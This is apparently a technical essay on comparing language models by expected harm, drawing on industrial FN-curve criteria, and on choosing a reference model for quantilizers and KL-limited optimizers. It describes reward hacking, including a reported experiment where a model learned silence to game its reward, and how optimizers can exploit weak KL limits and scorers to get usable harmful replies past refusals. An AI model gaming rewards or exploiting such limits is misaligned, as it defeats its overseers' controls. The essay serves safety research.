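Regulators of chemical plants have dealt with the same choice for decades. They draw an *FN-curve*, which plots the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people against N, and compare it with a limit line. In the notation of TU Delft, the line is

frequency of n or more deaths ≤ C / nᵃ

where C sets the height of the line and a sets its steepness. If a = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer, and engineers call the line risk neutral. Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, points out that the product of frequency and deaths is then the same at every point on the line. If a = 2, the larger accident has to be a hundred times rarer, and the line is risk averse.

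The Dutch criterion for industrial sites has C = 0.001 and a = 2. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set a single point instead of a line. According to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, an internal circular that the agency has since withdrawn, assumed that this point lies on a line with a = 1. The table shows the highest yearly frequency each line allows:

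| Deaths | British point, extended with a = 1 | Dutch line, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The Dutch line is 100 times as strict as the British one for accidents with 10 deaths and 10,000 times as strict for those with 1,000. Neither line is an absolute limit, since Dutch authorities can allow a site that exceeds theirs if they justify the decision, and HSE calls its criteria guidelines. HSE based the point that fixes its line on one industrial area, Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. It warns that the criterion may not suit other kinds of risk, such as burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums. The numbers don't transfer to language models, but the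 choice of slope does. If a tuned model's harmful replies are 5 times worse, they have to be 5 times rarer to compensate under the British rule and 25 times rarer under the Dutch one. A model whose harmful replies are 10 times rarer would meet only the British requirement.

A Dutch advisory committee on flood defenses proposed another way to penalize large accidents. Its rule adds three standard deviations of the yearly number of deaths nationwide to the expected number and limits the total. A TU Delft textbook compares a system with a 1 percent chance per year of killing one person to a system with a 0.01 percent chance per year of killing 100. Both have an expected 0.01 deaths a year, but the standard deviations are about 0.1 and 1. (The textbook prints 0.0099 for the first, which is the variance.) The totals are 0.31 and 3.01, so the rarer, larger accident counts as about ten times as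 bad under this rule.

For a widely used model, the committee's rule would give much more weight to harms that arrive all at once, but barely any extra weight to small, common harms that accumulate slowly. If a million independent requests each have a 1 percent chance of doing one unit of damage, the expected damage is 10,000 units, and adding three standard deviations raises the total by only 3 percent. A single 1 in 10,000 chance of doing 100 million units of damage has the same expected damage, but adding three standard deviations makes the total about 300 times as large.

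European law on AI leaves the choice open. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the AI Act defines risk as a "combination" of how likely harm is and how severe it would be. EU product-safety law has nearly the same definition, quoted in the EU railway agency's glossary entry *Risk*. "Combination" doesn't have to mean multiplication, so any of the four rules would fit the wording. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that the EU's code of practice has developers estimate the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify. Two developers with identical data could reach opposite verdicts by combining these estimates differently. KIT's *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* notes that the Act's definition implies that risk is a quantity, but the Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, which call for a qualitative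 judgment.

### Whether severe outcomes deserve extra weight

Supporters of extra weight can point to how people react to disasters. TU Delft attributes the steeper Dutch line to public aversion to large numbers of deaths, since losing 1,000 people in one explosion may matter more to a society than 1,000 separate traffic deaths. This reaction has practical grounds, because a large disaster can overwhelm hospitals, destroy a community that would have supported the survivors and reduce trust in institutions. A society can also learn and recover from small losses, but some losses can't be reversed.

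The main objection to giving large accidents extra weight is that it can lead to more deaths. With an exponent of 2, one accident that kills 100 people counts as much as 10,000 accidents that kill one person each. A regulator following this rule would accept thousands of additional deaths to prevent the single large accident. That would be hard to justify to the families of people killed in the small accidents, whose deaths the rule counts for less.

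An exponent on severity can also count the same damage twice if the severity estimate for a disaster already includes effects such as overwhelmed hospitals and lost trust. It magnifies errors in severity too, and severity is usually less certain than frequency. If an evaluator overestimates severity by a factor of 10, an exponent of 2 makes the error a factor of 100.

HSE became more doubtful about extra weight over time. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, it wrote that adding up different kinds of harm may require weighting factors, such as one for deaths from a dreaded cause, for which "no generally agreed values exist." In a later circular, it reported that researchers had questioned giving large accidents explicit extra weight in calculations, and it told inspectors to base their judgments on the expected number of deaths. HSE's software still calculated a measure with extra weight,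 but only the expected number was supposed to guide decisions.

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that limit lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions, and that regulators should minimize average harm instead. Whether a plant passes depends only on the point where its curve is highest relative to the line, so a plant can fail while a more harmful one passes. In an invented example with C = 0.01 and a = 1, the only possible accident at one plant kills 100 people and has a yearly frequency of 0.00011. The plant fails because the limit for 100 deaths is 0.0001, although its expected number of deaths is only 0.011 a year. A second plant can have accidents that kill 1, 10 or 100 people, with yearly frequencies of 0.0081, 0.00081 and 0.00009. It passes because its curve stays below the line everywhere,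 although its expected number of deaths is 0.025 a year, more than twice as high.

This objection doesn't rule out giving severe harm extra weight, since a regulator could minimize an average in which large accidents count for more. But it suggests that a limit on severe harm is a poor way to choose between two models that both meet the limit or both exceed it.

Some reasons for caution don't affect the comparison. The Dutch flood committee's approach accepts a risk of death 10,000 times as high for mountaineers, who choose it, as for people living near a factory, who get no benefit from it. The victims of misuse haven't agreed to the risk either, which is a good reason to demand low risk from any model. But a factor that multiplies both models' harm equally cancels out of the break-even rule, so only a weight that changes with severity can change which model is worse.

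Plain expected harm seems the best main measure, provided that the severity estimates include the wider effects of a disaster. It treats victims equally and makes the assumptions easy to see. A separate limit on catastrophic harm can still be sensible when deciding whether to release a model. HSE similarly sets upper limits on individual risk and weighs costs and benefits below them. Abhishek and colleagues suggest the same order for language models, first excluding those whose worst cases exceed a stated tolerance and then choosing among the rest on other grounds.

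### Reporting the result

Evaluators should publish frequency and severity separately as well as together, so that readers can apply their own weights. Britain's National Risk Register does this for national emergencies. The Cabinet Office's entry *Accidental fire or explosion at an onshore major hazard (COMAH) site*, for example, plots likelihood and impact on separate five-point scales, with error bars on each. These scales are too coarse for comparing two models, because one likelihood band runs from 5 to 25 percent, and models whose rates differ fivefold could both fall within it. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), a work on safer fine-tuning, reports the share of 700 harmful prompts whose replies scored above a cutoff, and also the scores at seven points of the distribution, up to the 99th percentile. But those scores are a classifier's estimate of the probability that a reply is harmful,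 so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean more damage than 0.5.

Ranges are especially important when usable replies are rare. Suppose experts graded 200 harmful replies from each model in the 10,000-request example and found 2 usable ones from the pretrained model and 80 from the tuned one. The best estimate is still that the tuned model gives 13 times as many usable replies per request, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 3 to 53. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from having only two usable replies from the pretrained model. The break-even value of u is more stable, staying between about 10 and 19 percent across the plausible shares of usable replies.

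A sensitivity analysis changes one factor at a time and shows which of them could reverse the verdict. This one starts from u = 0.05, where the tuned model does 2.4 times as much harm:

| Factor | Range tried | Tuned model's harm divided by pretrained model's |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pretrained model's harmful replies that are usable | 0.3% to 3.6% | 2.7 to 1.7 |
| Share of tuned model's harmful replies that are usable | 33% to 47% | 2.1 to 2.8 |
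| Tuned model's frequency of harmful replies | 10% to 30% | 1.2 to 3.6 |
| Damage from an unusable reply (u) | 0 to 0.3 | 13.3 to 0.6 |

Only changing u brings the ratio below 1, so grading more replies would do little to settle which side of 1 it falls on. It would be more useful to test whether people given some of the unusable replies do any better on a harmless task than people given no reply.

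The choice of grader needs the same treatment. Wan and colleagues ran eight automatic graders on identical replies from two Llama chat models. With one grader, the success rate was 4.4 percent for Llama 2 and 1.9 percent for Llama 3. With another, it was 3.5 and 7.7 percent. A person who labeled all 1,040 replies found similar rates of 4.2 and 5.0 percent. Much of the disagreement arose because the first grader missed many replies to requests for fake news and fake reviews, and the second flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

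All eight graders agreed on 928 of the replies, and the other 112 included 39 of the 48 that the person had labeled harmful. Reading only the disputed replies would be a quick check, although it would miss any mistakes that all the graders share. For requests about weapons or hacking, the person's labels can measure how often a model complies but not how often its replies are usable, because the labeling rule counted a reply as harmful if it gave steps, even if the steps wouldn't work.

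The result also depends on the exponent, which sets how much extra weight severe harm gets. For the abusive messages, with u = 0.7, the tuned model counts as worse only if the exponent exceeds 5.2. That is far above the Dutch exponent of 2, so the result is robust. If u were 0.3, the tuned model would count as worse at any exponent above 1.5, and people with reasonable but different values would disagree about which model is worse.

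A full result for the plans in this example could read: "For novices who send one request, the tuned model causes about 2.4 times as much expected harm as the pretrained model. This assumes that an unusable reply does 5 percent as much damage as a usable one, a figure nobody has measured. If the true figure is above 16 percent, the pretrained model causes more expected harm."

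## Choosing a reference model for a limited optimizer

Expected harm also matters when developers use one model to limit another system. Some safety proposals require a powerful system to stay close to a less powerful *reference model*, whose outputs the developers trust at least to some degree. This limits how much more harm the system can do than the reference model would, so the limit on the system's expected harm depends on the reference model's expected harm. A pretrained model or a helpful-only model could serve as the reference.

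Developers want to limit optimization because they can't score outputs perfectly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N replies and an automatic scorer picks the best. As N grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be a reply the scorer overrated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyzes a typical result in which harder selection improves true quality up to a threshold and then reduces it. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, note that developers of leading language models respond by penalizing the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself.

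### How a quantilizer limits harm

Jessica Taylor proposed a simple limited optimizer, the *quantilizer*. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, defines it as a system that ranks a reference distribution's outputs by expected score and picks one at random from the top few percent. The parameter q sets that fraction, so a quantilizer with q = 0.05 picks from the best 5 percent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. If someone picks at random from the 50 best-looking apples in a heap of 1,000, the chance of getting the rotten one is at most 1 in 50, however good it looks. Someone who always takes the best-looking apple could get the rotten one every time.

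The guarantee takes two steps to derive. Let R(a) be the probability that the reference gives output a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The top outputs have a combined probability of q under the reference. The quantilizer drops everything else and scales these up by 1/q so that they sum to 1. No output gets a larger boost than that, so

Q(a) ≤ R(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that output a does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all outputs gives

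expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the reference

With q = 0.05, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 20 times that of the reference. This holds even if nobody knows which outputs are harmful. For a given q, the bound depends only on the reference's expected harm, so it is the same whether that harm comes from many mildly harmful outputs or a few terrible ones.

The true worst case is the average harm of the reference's worst 5 percent of outputs. The bound equals this only when harmful outputs make up no more than 5 percent of the total, and otherwise it is too high. If 30 percent of a reference's outputs each do 0.3 units of harm and the rest do none, its expected harm is 0.09 and the bound is 1.8, but the true worst case is 0.3.

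LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design, but an approximation is easy to build for single replies. A developer can draw 100 replies from the reference, keep the five with the highest scores and pick one of those at random. An output a appears 100 × R(a) times on average, and each appearance has at most a 1 in 5 chance of being picked, so the cap of 20 still holds. Best-of-20 sampling has the same cap. A smaller q requires more draws, since using a cap of 1,000 fully takes at least 1,000 draws.

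A guarantee about harm doesn't make the system good at its task. In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilizers on two simulated control problems and a pinball game, with human play as the reference and a deliberately flawed score. In all three, the quantilizers did better than systems that maximized the score. But they clearly beat imitation of the human players in only one, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two.

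### Why a KL limit is weaker

Most language model training limits the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* from the reference instead. For a new system P and a reference R, it is

KL(P‖R) = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a)/R(a))

The KL divergence from the reference model is the average, over the new system's outputs, of the logarithm of how much likelier each output has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 makes each of its possible outputs 20 times as likely, so its divergence is ln 20, or about 3 nats. But a divergence of 3 nats doesn't cap the increase at 20 times for every system. A system with that divergence can make one output thousands of times as likely if it leaves the relative probabilities of most other outputs roughly unchanged.

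Consider two references with the same expected harm of 0.01. The "mild" reference does 1 unit of harm with probability 0.01, and the "severe" reference does 100 units with probability 0.0001. If an optimizer raises the probability of harm from h to p and changes nothing else, its divergence is

p ln(p/h) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − h))

Setting this to 3 gives p = 0.77 for the mild reference and p = 0.40 for the severe one. Harm has become 77 times as likely in one case and about 4,000 times as likely in the other. The worst cases are:

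| Limit on the optimizer | Mild reference | Severe reference |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chi-squared divergence of 19 | 0.44 | 4.4 |
| KL divergence of 3 nats | 0.77 | 40 |

The middle row uses chi-squared divergence, which Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) recommend in place of KL in *Correlated Proxies*. It averages the likelihood ratio instead of its logarithm, then subtracts 1, so it penalizes large ratios more heavily. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 has a chi-squared divergence of 19. In four realistic test settings, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a chi-squared penalty often led to better true performance than a KL penalty and was less sensitive to its strength. In the example, chi-squared divergence cuts the severe reference's worst case by a factor of nine, though it still treats severe harm as worse than mild harm with the same average.

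A KL limit protects well only against outputs that are extremely improbable under the reference. To keep the chance of a harmful output below 1 percent at 3 nats, its probability under the reference would have to be about 10⁻¹³³. For the quantilizer, 1 in 2,000 would be enough.

This explains why KL limits can work for copyright. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026) keeps a strong model that may have memorized books within a fixed KL budget of a small model trained only on openly licensed text. If the small model gives each token of a 100-token passage a probability of 1 percent, the whole passage has a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰, and even a budget of 20 nats lets the combined system reproduce it only about 4 percent of the time. The method closed up to 75 percent of the measured gap in copying between the strong model and the small one. Instructions for something harmful are different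 because they can be worded in many ways, and the combined probability of those wordings under a pretrained model may be one in a thousand.

One can also cap the likelihood ratio directly. He and colleagues prove a version of their guarantee for the largest likelihood ratio, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) caps that ratio to keep a new system near one already known to be safe.

A developer who sets a KL limit should state whether it covers a token or a whole reply. Even a limit of 0.1 nats per token allows 50 nats over 500 tokens. That is the divergence of a quantilizer with q of about 2 × 10⁻²², which hardly restricts anything. Cohen and colleagues likewise advise developers to think in terms of the total.

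### Harm with a heavy tail

The severe reference had only one level of harm. Real harms range from an insult to a mass-casualty attack, and their distribution may be *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the size grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL limit does not bound the average of a heavy-tailed quantity. Another distribution can have an average as high as one likes while its KL divergence from the original is as close to zero as one likes.

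The proof raises the probability of extreme outcomes enough to make expected harm large while keeping the divergence small. Suppose that under the reference, harm exceeds t units with probability 1/t² for any t of 1 or more, so expected harm is 2 units. If an optimizer raises the chance of exceeding 1,000 units from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, expected harm is at least 10 units, and the divergence is only 0.08 nats. If it raises the chance of exceeding a billion units from 10⁻¹⁸ to 1 in a million, expected harm is at least 1,000 units, and the divergence is less than 0.00003 nats. For a quantilizer with q = 0.05, expected harm with this reference is bounded by 2/0.05 = 40 units, and the exact worst case is about 9.

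Kwa and colleagues wrote about errors in the score rather than harm. When those errors are heavy-tailed, a system can get an enormous score under a tight KL limit while its outputs are no better than the reference's. When the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, relaxing the KL penalty enough raises true quality to any desired level. They also argue from a toy model that when a system is at its KL limit, the quality of its ordinary outputs will tend to fall before its extreme outputs become rarer.

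Existing scorers seem to be on the safe side of this line. Kwa and colleagues tested two and found score distributions that mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the scorers would overrate. A model that produced the best find 1 percent of the time would have used up 13 nats and gained almost nothing in average score. But this evidence concerns the tail of the score, and the tail of harm can be heavy even if the tail of the score is light. Harm can't be infinite, since there is only so much to destroy, but that limit gives little protection because it still allows the worst possible outcome.

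### Pretrained or helpful-only

For a quantilizer with a fixed q, the reference with lower expected harm is better, so only the strong form of the multiplier claim matters. If instruction tuning made harmful outputs five times as severe but one-fifth as frequent, the bound on the quantilizer's expected harm wouldn't change. A helpful-only model probably has higher expected harm, so it would be the worse reference on harm alone.

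Under a KL limit, the weak form matters too. If two references have the same expected harm, the one whose harm is rarer and more severe has a higher worst case, as the two references above show. The KL limit in effect gives severe harm extra weight, although nobody chose that weighting. A safety-trained model whose failures are rare but severe could therefore be a good reference for a quantilizer and a poor one for a KL-limited system.

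Cohen and colleagues show that a pretrained model isn't trustworthy merely because it imitates people, most of whom never do anything terrible. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor assigns a small probability to the person it imitates doing something strange, especially if the strange behavior is simple to describe. An optimizer can exploit that probability. In their formal model, the KL penalty for switching to a simple, nearly score-maximizing strategy stays small no matter how safely the imitated people behave, and more training data reduces the problem extremely slowly.

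Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with a pretrained Mixtral model as the reference. A copy of the model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies had a positive tone. With a total budget of 20 nats, the copy learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, which reliably scored 0.5 out of 1. With 10 nats it did this less consistently. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly doesn't answer a student. GPT-3.5 judged the unoptimized model's transcripts better than the 10-nat version's 85 percent of the time and better than the 20-nat version's 89 percent of the time.

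A silent teacher is harmless, but the experiment shows that developers have to measure the reference model's expected harm directly, because they can't infer it from the people who wrote its training data. Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference, which gives each output the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people would give it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a human for help. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

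### How the prompt changes the bound

A reference model's expected harm depends on the prompt. A pretrained model and a helpful-only model are both almost harmless when someone asks about a rubbing bicycle brake, so either would work as the reference. On a request for dangerous instructions, a helpful-only model might give usable help 60 percent of the time. The quantilizer's bound is then 20 × 60 percent, or 1,200 percent, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 100 percent.

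Low average harm across all text gives little reassurance about a single prompt. Carey pointed out in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) that prompting a language model resembles quantilizing with a very low q, equal to the chance that a human would write that prompt. This is because expected harm after a prompt can be as high as the average harm across all text divided by the prompt's probability. If human text did an average of a millionth of a unit of harm per document and one document in a billion began with the prompt, the bound would be 1,000 units.

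Developers can vary q by prompt. To keep expected harm at or below 0.01, they can use a q of 0.05 or more on a prompt where the reference's expected harm is 0.0005, but they need at least 0.5 where it is 0.005. Where it is 0.02, even the unmodified reference exceeds the limit, and the system should refuse. He et al. do something similar for copyright. Before generating any text, their method reduces the KL budget if the strong model assigns the prompt's words much higher probability than the small model does, a sign that the strong model may have memorized the source.

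Varying q requires an estimate of harm for each prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) presents an algorithm that searches the tree of likely replies to compute a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply to a given prompt. A high lower bound can rule out a reference model for that prompt, but showing that the model is safe enough would require an upper bound.

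The guarantee also covers only one choice at a time, and MIRI notes that Taylor found quantilizers to behave poorly in repeated games. If a system quantilizes three replies separately with q = 0.05, a particular set of three can become 20³, or 8,000, times as likely. This matters for a plan that someone pieces together from all three replies, but not for abusive messages, whose harm adds up reply by reply.

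### Selecting for usefulness also selects usable harm

The worst case assumes that the score favors harmful outputs. On harmful requests, most scorers do favor them, because they reward relevant, specific and complete replies, which are the ones a malicious user can act on. If score and harm were unrelated, the quantilizer would do no more harm than its reference.

Suppose 0.6 percent of a pretrained model's replies to some harmful request are usable, compared with 60 percent of a helpful-only model's. Both shares are invented. If the scorer ranks usable replies above all others, the quantilizer's replies are usable this often:

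| Reference | No selection | q = 0.05 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.6% | 12% | 60% |
| Helpful-only | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Without selection, the helpful-only model gives 100 times as many usable replies, but with selection at q = 0.01 it gives fewer than twice as many. Selection therefore provides much of the increase in usable replies that instruction tuning would have provided. A patient user can get a similar benefit by asking again, but the scorer also picks out the good reply for someone who couldn't recognize it.

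Refusals offer little protection against this kind of scorer either, because it ranks them near the bottom as useless to the user. If a safety-trained reference refuses 90 percent of the time and gives usable help 8 percent of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 would give usable help every time. If the reference gave usable help only once in 10,000 replies, the quantilizer would give it at most once in 500. A scorer that ranks harmful replies below refusals would avoid the problem, but only for the harmful replies it can recognize.

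### When the pretrained model is too weak

The main objection to a pretrained reference is that it is bad at the task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that limiting optimization won't be worthwhile because it restricts all of a system's abilities. A weak reference makes this restriction worse. If only 1 percent of a pretrained model's answers to a hard but legitimate question are good, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 will give a good answer at most 20 percent of the time. To get one every time, its developers have to lower q to 0.01, which raises the bound on harm from 20 to 100 times the reference's expected harm.

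If 40 percent of a helpful-only model's answers are good, q can be 0.4, and the bound is only 2.5 times the reference's expected harm. Suppose the pretrained model does 0.0001 units of harm per answer on this kind of question and the helpful-only model does 0.001. The bound is then 0.01 with the pretrained model as the reference and 0.0025 with the helpful-only model. The helpful-only model is the better reference because its bound is lower, even though it does ten times as much harm per answer.

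In general, a quantilizer that always gives a good answer has a bound of

expected harm of the reference / share of the reference's answers that are good

Instruction tuning improves the reference if it raises the share of good answers by a larger factor than it raises expected harm. In the example, the share rose 40-fold and harm 10-fold. A larger rise in good answers than in harm is plausible for long tasks, which a pretrained model rarely finishes, and less so for short ones. The rule assumes a scorer that reliably ranks good answers first. A poor scorer would require an even smaller q, and the pretrained model would again need the larger reduction.

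The helpful-only model loses this advantage on harmful requests, because its good answers to them are the harm. A developer therefore has to measure both quantities on the prompts the system will receive. A helpful-only reference could be safer for a closed system that gets only vetted engineering questions. A pretrained reference looks better for a public chatbot until the developer lowers q to make the chatbot useful. At q = 0.01, the chatbot would give usable help with the harmful request above up to 60 percent of the time.

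Neither kind of reference is ideal. A tuned model's replies tend to be similar, so picking the best of them gains less than picking the best of a varied set. A safety-trained model that refuses harmful requests very reliably but answers ordinary questions as well as the helpful-only model would be a better reference than either. Developers would have no reason to prefer a helpful-only model unless refusals got in the way of legitimate work.
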